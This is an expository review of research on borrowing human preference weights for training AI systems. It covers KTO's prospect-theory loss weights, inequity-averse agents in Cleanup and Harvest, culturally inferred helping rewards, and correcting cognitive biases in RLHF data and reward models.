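KTO needs only a question, an answer and a label marking the answer as desirable or undesirable. It starts with two identical copies of a language model. Training changes one and leaves the other, called the reference model, fixed.

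The method first calculates an **implied reward** for each answer:

r = log(probability of the answer under the trained model ÷ its probability under the reference model)

An answer that has become twice as likely has an implied reward of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has −0.69. This is an unusual use of "reward", since it measures how far training has already moved the model. The name makes sense because of an older method, in which a model learns to earn a reward but is penalized for straying from the reference model. Under that method, the best policy's log ratio equals the reward divided by the strength of the penalty, minus an amount that is the same for every answer to a given question. A researcher can therefore calculate the reward from the probabilities, apart from that amount.

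The unknown amount matters for prospect theory because it can turn losses into gains if the reference point stays the same. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward for every answer to a question changes neither the best policy nor which answers people are predicted to prefer. Comparisons between answers therefore can't show whether someone regards both as good or both as bad.

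KTO's reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of the answers the model being trained would give. Generating those answers is slow, so the program estimates z₀ by pairing each question with the answer to a different one, averaging the implied rewards and replacing a negative average with zero. The reference point discourages the model from raising the probability of a good answer by making many other answers more likely as well, because the reference point would then rise too and the good answer would gain little relative to it.

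Next comes the value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not use the human curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable. This is probably because the slope of x^0.88 grows without limit as x approaches zero, and zero is where training starts, since the two models are identical. They used the logistic function instead:

- v = λ_D / (1 + e^(−β(r − z₀))) for a desirable answer
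- v = λ_U / (1 + e^(−β(z₀ − r))) for an undesirable answer

Training raises the average of v, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The number β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the curve flattens.

The logistic curve, like the human one, flattens in both directions from the reference point, but much more. With β at 0.1, an answer 30 units above the reference point affects training only 18 percent as much as one at the reference point. On the human curve, the slope at a gain of 30 is still about two-thirds of the slope at a gain of 1.

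Two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, replace the single loss weight, and both are 1 by default. They depend on an answer's label, whereas the human loss weight depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. During training, a good answer can therefore be below the reference point and still get λ_D. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the weights correspond to the human loss weight only at convergence, when every good answer is above the reference point and every bad one is below it.

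### The human number

To test the weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model called Zephyr for one pass through UltraFeedback, a collection of judged answers. They kept the weight on bad answers at 1 and varied the weight on good ones. The table gives the resulting ratio, with scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), a set of hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval):

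| Weight on bad answers relative to good ones | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A ratio of 2, the closest to the human figure, cut the BBH score by 22 points, leaving it below the 46.3 of a model trained only to imitate good answers. The 1.3-point gain on HumanEval is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about two of the test's 164 problems.

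On this data, equal weights were best for the two reasoning tests. Doubling the weight on good answers also hurt performance, and on GSM8K it hurt more than doubling the weight on bad ones. So the experiment doesn't show that gains should be weighted more than losses.

The scores come from one model and one dataset, and the table gives no range across repeated runs. BBH scoring also counts only exact matches, so part of the sudden drop between 1.33 and 2 could come from a change in how the model worded its answers.

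For general use, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer would count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one. They suggest that gains matter more because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is penalized no more than a blank one. They expect that more weight on bad answers may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output, but the benchmarks in the table don't test this.

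### The human form

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed the shape of the value function while keeping equal weights:

| Value function | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Flattens for gains but not for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The straight line probably failed because training can always make a bad answer less likely, and a straight line rewards each reduction as much as the first. A curve that flattens gives almost no reward for further reductions once the answer is unlikely enough.

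These results favour a curve that flattens on both sides, as the human curve does, but they don't show that it works because it resembles the human one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO almost ignores answers very far from the reference point, provided the model's sensitivity to its own parameters stays bounded. This can be useful, because if the model assigns an extremely low probability to a supposedly good answer, that answer may be mislabelled. Any method that discounted extreme examples might have the same advantage, whether or not people judge outcomes that way. The comparison also didn't include the human curve itself, which has an exponent of 0.88.

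### Whose loss aversion is it?

KTO's value function describes someone judging the model's answers, and it does not make the model itself averse to losses. A model trained with a weight of 2 on bad answers would still recommend a bet with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 if the judges liked that recommendation.

The loss weight instead affects how much approval an answer needs. Suppose a share p of the labels for an answer are good and the rest are bad. From the formulas in Ethayarajh and colleagues' proof about contradictory feedback, training makes the answer more likely only if

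p·λ_D > (1 − p)·λ_U

With equal weights on good and bad answers, training makes an answer more likely if more than half of people approve of it. With a weight of 2 on bad answers, that threshold rises to about 67 percent, and with 2.25 it rises to about 69 percent. An answer that 60 percent of people like would therefore become less likely. That could be sensible for medical advice, but it would discourage many good answers to harmless questions.

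The test of the weights used UltraFeedback, whose judgements come from an AI model rather than people. If the aim is to match the judge, a weight measured in humans may be the wrong one to use. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated loss weights from language models' own choices between gambles and found values from 0.88 to 1.585. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a loss weight of about 1 in the reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models under emotionally neutral prompts. But a model's choices between gambles may not reflect the weights it gives to good and bad text.

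The same doubt applies to human judges. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the curve for gambles over money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. For example, someone who hates losing $100 may not mind a poor film recommendation.

### Methods that followed

Later methods mostly keep KTO's form but let engineers choose the weights. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies it to feedback on each step of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to computer code. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one word at a time. All three keep the logistic curve, the reference point and two adjustable weights.

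The meaning of "loss aversion" has also shifted. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adapts KTO to comparisons between pairs of answers and describes its logistic weights as implementing loss aversion. But those weights are largest for close contests, near the reference point, and caring most about close contests does not necessarily mean minding losses more than gains.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) uses prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, which KTO had left out. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. For example, someone with a 60 percent chance of winning $50 and a 20 percent chance of winning $100 treats these chances as 50 and 30 percent. Liu and colleagues argue that some standard training methods already produce a similar distortion by limiting how far each word's probability can move in one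 update.

Researchers added two changes to KTO and two other methods. The first regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. The second limits the ratio of each word's probability under the two models to between 0.22 and 4.48. Without these changes, models trained on their own fresh answers won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often in tests of following instructions as models trained on a fixed collection of answers. With them, the fixed collection worked as well as fresh answers, and one method trained more than six times faster than its fresh-answer version.

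This result is useful, but it is weak evidence that human perception explains the improvement. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, although closing the gap completely also required the limits on probability ratios. Liu and colleagues chose the limits that performed best rather than deriving them from measurements of people. The changes also helped with mathematics, where a program checks the answers and nobody has to perceive a probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because mathematical reasoning is still expressed in human language. They acknowledge that prospect theory is not guaranteed to extend to text.

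### Loss weights for safe control

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends weighting bad answers more heavily on the grounds that a bad label rules out part of the space of possible answers, while a good label identifies only one acceptable answer among many. This argument is plausible for firm prohibitions, such as never revealing a patient's records. It is less convincing for mathematics, where ruling out one wrong answer leaves endless others and the KTO scores are evidence against it.

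A task where some failures are dangerous is a better test of the argument. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, trained simulated robots and vehicles on short recordings of behaviour. Their method, PreSa, uses comparisons to learn which behaviour does the task better and labels to learn which behaviour is safe.

The safety part adapts KTO. It adds up the log ratios for every action in a recording, subtracts the average over all recordings and puts the result through a logistic curve, with separate weights for safe and unsafe recordings. The table shows the results on eight tasks from BulletGym, a set of simulated robot environments, where a cost below 1 counts as safe:

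| Total weight on unsafe recordings relative to safe ones | Average cost | Tasks with safe behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 7 of 8 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 5 of 8 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 2.42 | 3 of 8 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 2.83 | 4 of 8 | 0.12 |

Here, weighting losses more heavily did help, as Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected for tasks where avoiding harm matters most. But the human-like ratio of 2 did not keep the average cost within the limit, while a ratio of 10 did. No single ratio suited both these environments and the SafetyGym environments, where Gong and colleagues gave safe recordings twice the total weight of unsafe ones.

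It is also unclear whether to compare the human ratio with the ratio of the groups' total weights or the ratio of weights per recording, which differ when one kind of recording is more common. In a rolling-ball task under the strictest safety limit, unsafe recordings outnumbered safe ones about four to one. Giving the unsafe group ten times the total weight therefore made each unsafe recording count about 2.5 times as much as a safe one, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. In a drone task, where safe recordings were more common, the same setting made each unsafe recording count nearly 14 times as much.

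Here too, removing the reference point raised the average cost, from 0.81 to 1.93, though it also raised the average reward, from 0.41 to 0.53. A program labelled the recordings using known costs, so the best weights in these tests reflect the tasks and the training method rather than anyone's dislike of accidents.

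## What happened when human social preferences were given to learning agents?

KTO kept the shape of human loss aversion but worked best with weights other than the human ones. Researchers who gave artificial agents a human-like dislike of inequality also mostly found the weights by search instead of measuring them in people. These agents can learn to cooperate where ordinary learners fail. One study, however, estimated weights from people's behaviour and then used them in a new task.

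### Envy and guilt in a formula

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people care about the gap between their own payoff and other people's. With two players, the first player's reward is

U₁ = x₁ − α·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β·max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs, α is the weight on having less than the other player (envy), and β is the weight on having more (guilt). With more players, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players.

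Suppose two players split 10 so that one gets 8 and the other gets 2. With an α of 0.47 and a β of 0.33, which are close to the human averages, their rewards are:

- Player with 2: 2 − 0.47 × 6 = −0.82
- Player with 8: 8 − 0.33 × 6 = 6.02

In the Ultimatum Game, the player offered 2 would reject the split, because rejection leaves both players with nothing and a reward of 0. The player would accept an offer of 3, which would bring a reward of 3 − 0.47 × 4 = 1.12.

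Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and is below 1. They consider a β of 1 implausible because someone with it would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead by a dollar. They set no upper limit on α. A person with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by $1.25.

### What people's weights look like

Most people seem to have some preference of this kind. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, conclude from a review of the evidence that purely self-interested people are a minority. The size of the weights is much less certain. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles:

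| | Weight on being behind (α) | Weight on being ahead (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the average | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Simple mean, games against another player | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Simple mean, choices made alone | 0.12 | 0.31 |

The type of task changes both weights. In a game, rejecting a low offer also punishes the person who made it, so α may include a wish to retaliate. When people choose between two ways of dividing money, nobody has treated them badly, and the median α is slightly below zero. An engineer who wants to copy people's dislike of having less than others would therefore have to decide whether to include retaliation.

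Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy outweighs guilt held in only 57 of the 140 cases where researchers had estimated both weights. The two weights were also almost uncorrelated, so an engineer could not infer one from the other.

Giving agents an accurate average of human weights can still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose someone can divide 10 between themselves and another person. Giving away 1 costs them 1 but shrinks the gap by 2, so they will give only if their β is above 0.5. To match the results of early experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 percent of people have a β of 0, 30 percent have 0.25 and 40 percent have 0.6. An agent with the average β, 0.315, would keep everything, but 40 percent of these people would give away half. A group of agents would need the whole spread of weights to behave like this group of people.

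### Fairness in Cleanup and Harvest

The formula applies to a single division of money. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for agents that act over many steps. Groups of five reinforcement learners played two games in which each apple an agent collected earned it a reward of 1:

- In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody keeps a separate body of water free of waste. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best by collecting apples while the others clean.
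- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped. Each agent is tempted to pick quickly before the others do.

In both games, agents can also fine each other. A fine costs the agent that imposes it 1 and the target 50.

The formula needs adapting because agents eat at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a step later, the first would briefly feel guilt and then envy, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals of recent rewards:

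new total = d × old total + latest reward

where d is slightly below 1, so that old apples gradually stop counting. They let each agent see everyone's total and applied the penalties for envy and guilt at every step.

Ordinary learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected many apples, with two of the agents doing most of the cleaning. Envy did not help, because fining an agent does not teach it to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples by fining the agents that took too many. The group lost a large part of its reward to these fines.

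Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. That α is more than ten times the human average and higher than any of the 145 estimates Nunnari and Pozzi collected, and the β is about a seventh of the human average.

The running totals make even this comparison misleading. Suppose d is 0.975, the value in a follow-up study, and one agent eats an apple while the other four eat none. Its lead shrinks slowly, and it incurs the guilt penalty at every step until the lead is gone. Ignoring discounting, the total penalty is 0.05 × (1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …) = 0.05 × 40 = 2, twice the apple's reward of 1. A person with a β of 0.33 who gained 1 in a one-off game would lose only 0.33 to guilt. So a weight that looks much smaller than the human one can have about six times the effect.

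The penalties also worked partly by making learning easier. An agent that takes too many apples suffers the consequences much later, and reinforcement learners are bad at linking an action to a delayed effect. The guilt and envy penalties give an earlier signal because they arrive as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. The best weights may therefore depend on how far ahead the learner can link its actions to their effects, as the best weight on novelty did for Sorg and colleagues' bird.

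In a separate test, the agents behaved somewhat like people in economics experiments. Some guilty agents could press a button that sent their own uneaten apples to another player, and they did so even though they could only lose apples by it. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples. Ordinary agents did neither. No people played these versions, so the agents' behavior resembles only the general pattern of human results. Hughes and colleagues borrowed the form of the preference from people, and the game determined which half of the formula was useful.

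### Evolving the weights

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues used simulated evolution to set the weights in the same two games. Each agent had a small neural network that computed an extra reward from the recent rewards of all five players. Agents learned within their lifetimes, while selection and mutation changed the networks over a longer period.

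Whether agents evolved to cooperate depended on how they were matched and selected. When each agent had its own network, met others at random and survived according to its own score, evolution produced selfish networks. These agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without an extra reward, and only moderately better in Harvest. Cooperation emerged when cooperative agents mostly met each other, and also when all five players shared one network and selection favoured the networks whose groups earned the most in total. These groups did about as well as the hand-designed agents of 2018.

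The successful networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value other agents' rewards, which is closer to generosity than to a dislike of inequality. In Harvest, the network had two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also had to stop each other from taking too much. So even the form of the human preference was not always the best, and a network that evolved for one game might do badly in the other.

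### Judging others without seeing their rewards

The agents in both studies could read one another's rewards directly. People can't do this, and neither could a robot working among them. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then uses what it sees happening to others to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. It uses these estimates in a standard social preference, such as envy and guilt or a wish for others to do well.

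The experiments used versions of Cleanup and Harvest and a third game, Escape Room. In Escape Room with five players, at least three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, before the others can leave through a door and receive 10 points each. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and received nothing. The best agents using estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards.

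In Cleanup, agents with envy and guilt produced more with estimated rewards than with true ones, and their poorest member earned more than twice as much. Greater accuracy was probably not the reason the estimates helped. Mohamed and colleagues also let the agents with estimated rewards consider the future rewards they would expect in each other's position. Without that, an agent that is cleaning looks worse off than one that is eating, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents with true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether.

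The type of preference also affected who benefited. Five agents with true rewards and a wish for others to do well collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Agents with envy, guilt and estimated rewards collected about 12 percent fewer apples but shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

In Harvest, the preference that had protected the apples in the 2018 study led to heavy losses. With the same formula and true rewards, the group's total was about −1,935, because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined each other. Mohamed and colleagues used seven agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

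The weights did not carry over either. Mohamed and colleagues tuned them separately for each game and group size. They tried two methods of using the estimates, one that adds the social preference to the reward and one that changes how strongly each action is reinforced. The second method rescales its scores first, so they warn that the two methods' weights can't be compared to judge which preference is stronger.

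The method has each agent judge others by its own rewards, so it works best when all agents have the same rewards. When two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1, the method still supported cooperation, but those two ate about as many apples as the others. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events. For example, a robot that never gets hungry would have no reason to think that a person who missed lunch was worse off.

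### Comparing agents with people

Unlike these studies, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people playing the same game, a version of Cleanup. Its 120 participants played in groups of five for 14 rounds of about two minutes. In half of the rounds, each player had their own colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other half, the other players looked alike and nobody could see how much anyone else had cleaned. The groups cleaned more and earned more when players could recognise each other.

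The 2018 agents would probably not show this difference, because their penalties depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. The new agents cared about their reputation instead. Their reward had the same form as Fehr and Schmidt's, but it compared work, not payoffs:

reward = apples − α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The weight α was 2.4 to 3.0 and β was 0.16 to 0.20, so agents mainly disliked cleaning less than average. To imitate anonymity, the researchers added noise to the agents' information about how much each player had cleaned.

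The agents also cleaned more and earned more when they could recognise each other. This is weak evidence that they resembled people, because the noise disrupted the information their extra reward depended on. A more interesting match is that both people and agents took turns at cleaning instead of dividing the water into territories, although nothing in the reward favoured taking turns. The game, rather than the borrowed preference, may explain this. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to discover, since an agent that sees a cleaner return to the field soon notices the apples running out.

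The two experiments can't show whether people and agents cooperated to the same degree, because their settings differed. For people, apples grew back faster, waste built up at a different rate, rounds had twice as many steps and fines were different. The researchers made these adjustments so that both groups faced a similar dilemma. They did not estimate α and β from the participants' play, so the experiments did not test weights measured in humans. People and agents were similar in how being recognisable affected them and in how their groups organised the work.

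### Learning how much to help from two groups of people

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a human social weight transfers, in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which they had 60 seconds to make and deliver as many onion soups as possible. The chef in the other half of the kitchen had to walk further for onions and called for help. Participants could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from making their own soups. They did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

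In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The gap was less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones.

Oliveira and colleagues then used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward function for each group. The inputs included whether the other chef had an onion and how many onions were in the player's own pot. They tested these functions in six new kitchens, some of which made helping easier and some harder. In all six, the function inferred from the Latino participants favoured sharing more than the one inferred from the White participants. The measure compares the reward for sharing an onion with the reward for cooking it, so it does not show how many onions an agent would share.

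The second test was a new game called Keep or Donate. An agent starts with 5 units of money and another player starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step and receive occasional pay, but the agent's pay is higher. At each step, the agent can keep its money or give the other player 1 unit. It receives a reward of 1 whenever it has money, a penalty of 1 when it has none, and a further reward w whenever the other player has money. The value of w came from the cooking game:

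| Agent | w |
|---|---|
| Never helps | 0 |
| Learned from White participants | 0.08 |
| Learned from Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Always helps | 1 |

The agent with the Latino participants' reward weight donated more often than the one with the White participants' reward weight. This remained true when the researchers changed the length of the game and the chances of larger expenses.

A difference between two groups of people carried over to a new task, but this was close to inevitable. If an agent plans perfectly, raising its weight on a feature can never make it collect less of that feature over the long run, so the agent with a weight of 0.27 was almost bound to be more generous than the one with 0.08. The test confirms that the method inferred different weights for the two groups, but it provides little evidence about whether those weights mean the same thing in the new game.

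How much each agent gives depends partly on the penalty for running out of money, which the designers chose and nobody measured. An agent that runs out of money for one step loses 2, the reward of 1 it misses plus the penalty of 1. Ignoring discounting, a donation that gives the other player one more step with money is worthwhile if it leaves the agent without money for fewer than w/2 extra steps. That limit is 0.04 steps for the agent with a w of 0.08 and 0.135 for the agent with a w of 0.27. If the designers had chosen a penalty of 9, the limits would have been 0.008 and 0.027, and both agents would have been much more cautious about giving.

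The researchers also had to connect the two games by hand, treating "the other chef has an onion" as "the other player has money" and "onions in my pot" as "I have money". Someone might give a stranger an onion in a video game but be less willing to give them money. Participants' pay did not depend on how many soups they delivered, so helping did not reduce their earnings.

The group difference may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues suggest that future studies look at gender and political views. The difference was also statistically significant only in the first round. Participants who received help from the computer program in the second round shared more in the third, much as people became more averse to unfairness after learning from the "Teacher" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.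 Weights inferred from the third round might therefore have been quite different.

No people played Keep or Donate. Oliveira and colleagues suggest asking members of both groups to play it, and say the agents would be culturally misaligned if their choices did not match the people's. They think this could happen because Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, even though the payoffs gave them no reason to.

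## Does a borrowed reward also import human biases?

Some participants who ignored the other chef in Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game may not have cared, while others may have been too rushed to notice the call for help. A reward inferred from their choices represents both groups as uncaring, so an agent trained on it could learn the rushed participants' mistake as a value.

Biases can reach an agent in at least three ways:

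- People make errors of judgement when they give the data, and choose something they would reject if they thought for longer.
- People hold biased values, such as a preference for their own group, and would defend those choices on reflection.
- The model is biased before it receives any reward, because of the text it learned from.

Correcting a human bias helps people get what they want if the bias is an error, but overrules them if it reflects something they value. Either way, the correction doesn't remove biases the model already had.

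### Discounting doubtful judgements

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns a reward that explains their choices, usually under the assumption that people choose by the softmax rule. Developers normally use one inverse temperature, τ, for every comparison, which assumes people are equally reliable whatever they are judging.

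Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set τ separately for each comparison. They use another language model to estimate the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, then calculate

τ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which τ falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

In a classic puzzle, Linda is an outspoken woman who campaigned against discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose four people compare the two answers and three choose the wrong one. If τ is the same for all four, the wrong answer gets the higher reward whatever τ is, because changing τ only changes the size of the gap between the rewards. The right answer gets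 the higher reward only if its τ is more than three times as high as the others'. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a D of 0.7 gives the wrong choices a τ of 0.12, and a D of 0.3 gives the right choice a τ of 0.88, which is enough.

The tests for human biases used two sets of questions. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The other has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The table shows how often models trained on the larger set gave the correct answer. Before this training, the model was correct 42 percent of the time.

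| Biased choices for each correct one in the training data | Same τ for every comparison | Adjusted τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

How well the method works depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, training with adjusted τ raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed τ. For the four where the judge performed close to chance, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. On the smaller set, the trained model did much better than models with a fixed τ, but its 8-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test had only 21 questions.

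A program, not human annotators, marked the biased answer as the preferred one in a chosen share of comparisons, so the experiment shows that the method can undo errors of a known kind. Horter and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge on the larger set. There are no known answers for how much people should mind losing money. The judge would have to decide whether refusing an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 is an error, and choices alone cannot settle that.

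The researchers left out questions about stereotyping because they regard it as a social rather than a cognitive bias. They also acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works better for the Linda puzzle than for someone who sincerely favours their own group.

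### Changing how people answer

Designers can also try to change people's answers before the learning algorithm uses them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, uses a simple delivery game. In one version, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. People watch two short clips of equal length and say which they prefer.

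Suppose the destination is five moves away and each clip lasts three moves:

| Clip | Points collected during the clip | Total if the vehicle then drives straight to the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Goes the other way to collect two coins | −1 | 41 |
| Drives towards the destination | −3 | 45 |

Most learning algorithms assume that people add up the points in each clip and therefore prefer the detour. But someone who judges the quality of the driving would prefer the direct route. An algorithm that assumed this person was adding up points would infer that they disliked coins, because the clips contain the same number of moves and differ only in the coins.

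The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging:

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Moved towards adding up points? | Moved towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
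| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The last two rows matter most in practice, because real developers do not know the true scores and often cannot train people on the task itself. Fatigue may explain why the training did not carry over to a new game, since judging decisions takes more calculation. People also tended to judge this way without any training, which left less room for change.

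Rewards learned from the altered answers usually led to better behaviour, but teaching people to add up points made the learned reward worse in the first game. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, one rewording significantly shifted people towards a way of judging it was not meant to encourage. The samples are small, and the statistical tests treat each comparison as independent, although the same ten or so people made dozens each.

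These experiments did not try to correct biases like the one in the Linda puzzle. Participants already knew the scoring, and the researchers changed only how participants turned it into a preference. The results still matter for measured weights, because someone who says they prefer the direct route may be answering a different question from the one the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people change their answers when they believe they are training a machine, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it better norms. Weights from such data might reflect how people want the machine to behave more than how they behave themselves.

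### Biases the model already has

Even perfect human data would not give every model the same values, because a reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. In response to a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom".

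The researchers then examined ten leading reward models, using 54 variations of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Compared with Gemma-based models, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any training on human preferences.

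To test whether human data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

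These tests mostly used single-word answers to abstract questions, which may reveal little about how a model would treat people. But the starting model can matter even if the reward model is perfect. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(β·reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose β is 1, "Love" has a reward 0.5 higher than "Freedom", and a model can give only these two answers. A model that starts with a 60 percent chance of saying "Love" ends with 71 percent, while one that starts with 40 percent ends with 52 percent. An engineer who applied the same human weights to both would get two different agents.

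People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so these biases may still come from people. They would come from the writers of that text rather than the people who judged the answers, so correcting the judges' data would not remove them.

### When a bias is useful

Some biases, however, may help a mind that has little time and makes noisy decisions. Confirmation bias in learning is the best-studied case. In experiments on this bias, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see what both pay. According to *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017), people learn more from results that support their choice, such as a win on the machine they picked or a loss on the other one.

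Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning* (2022), simulated learners with and without this bias. Suppose one machine pays out 65 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. An unbiased learner comes to value them at about 0.65 and 0.35. A learner that adjusts its estimates by 35 percent of the reward prediction error after confirming results, and 15 percent after disconfirming ones, ends up near 0.80 and 0.20. Its estimates are both wrong, but they are twice as far apart. With an inverse temperature of 5, and ignoring fluctuations in the estimates, the biased learner picks the better machine about 95 percent of the time and the unbiased one about 82 percent.

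The benefit depends on how noisy the decisions are. The table compares the average reward of a biased learner with that of one that simply averages everything it has seen:

| Inverse temperature | Advantage of the biased learner |
|---|---|
| No noise | −0.2% |
| 10 | +1.6% |
| 5 | +4.6% |
| 3.3 | +5.5% |

The researchers used the best learning rates for each noise level, so these figures are the largest benefit the bias could give. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* also reports a benefit for groups, and *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* proposes that the bias could help people interpret ambiguous results.

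Too much bias leads learners to keep choosing the wrong machine. One study that Lefebvre and colleagues cite found that people learn about three times as fast from confirming results as from disconfirming ones. If an agent has the same bias, always picks the machine it values more, and starts out wrongly favouring the 35 percent machine, their equations imply that it will come to value the worse machine at about 0.62 and the better one at 0.38, so it has no reason to switch. If the machines paid 80 and 20 percent, the same agent would correct itself.

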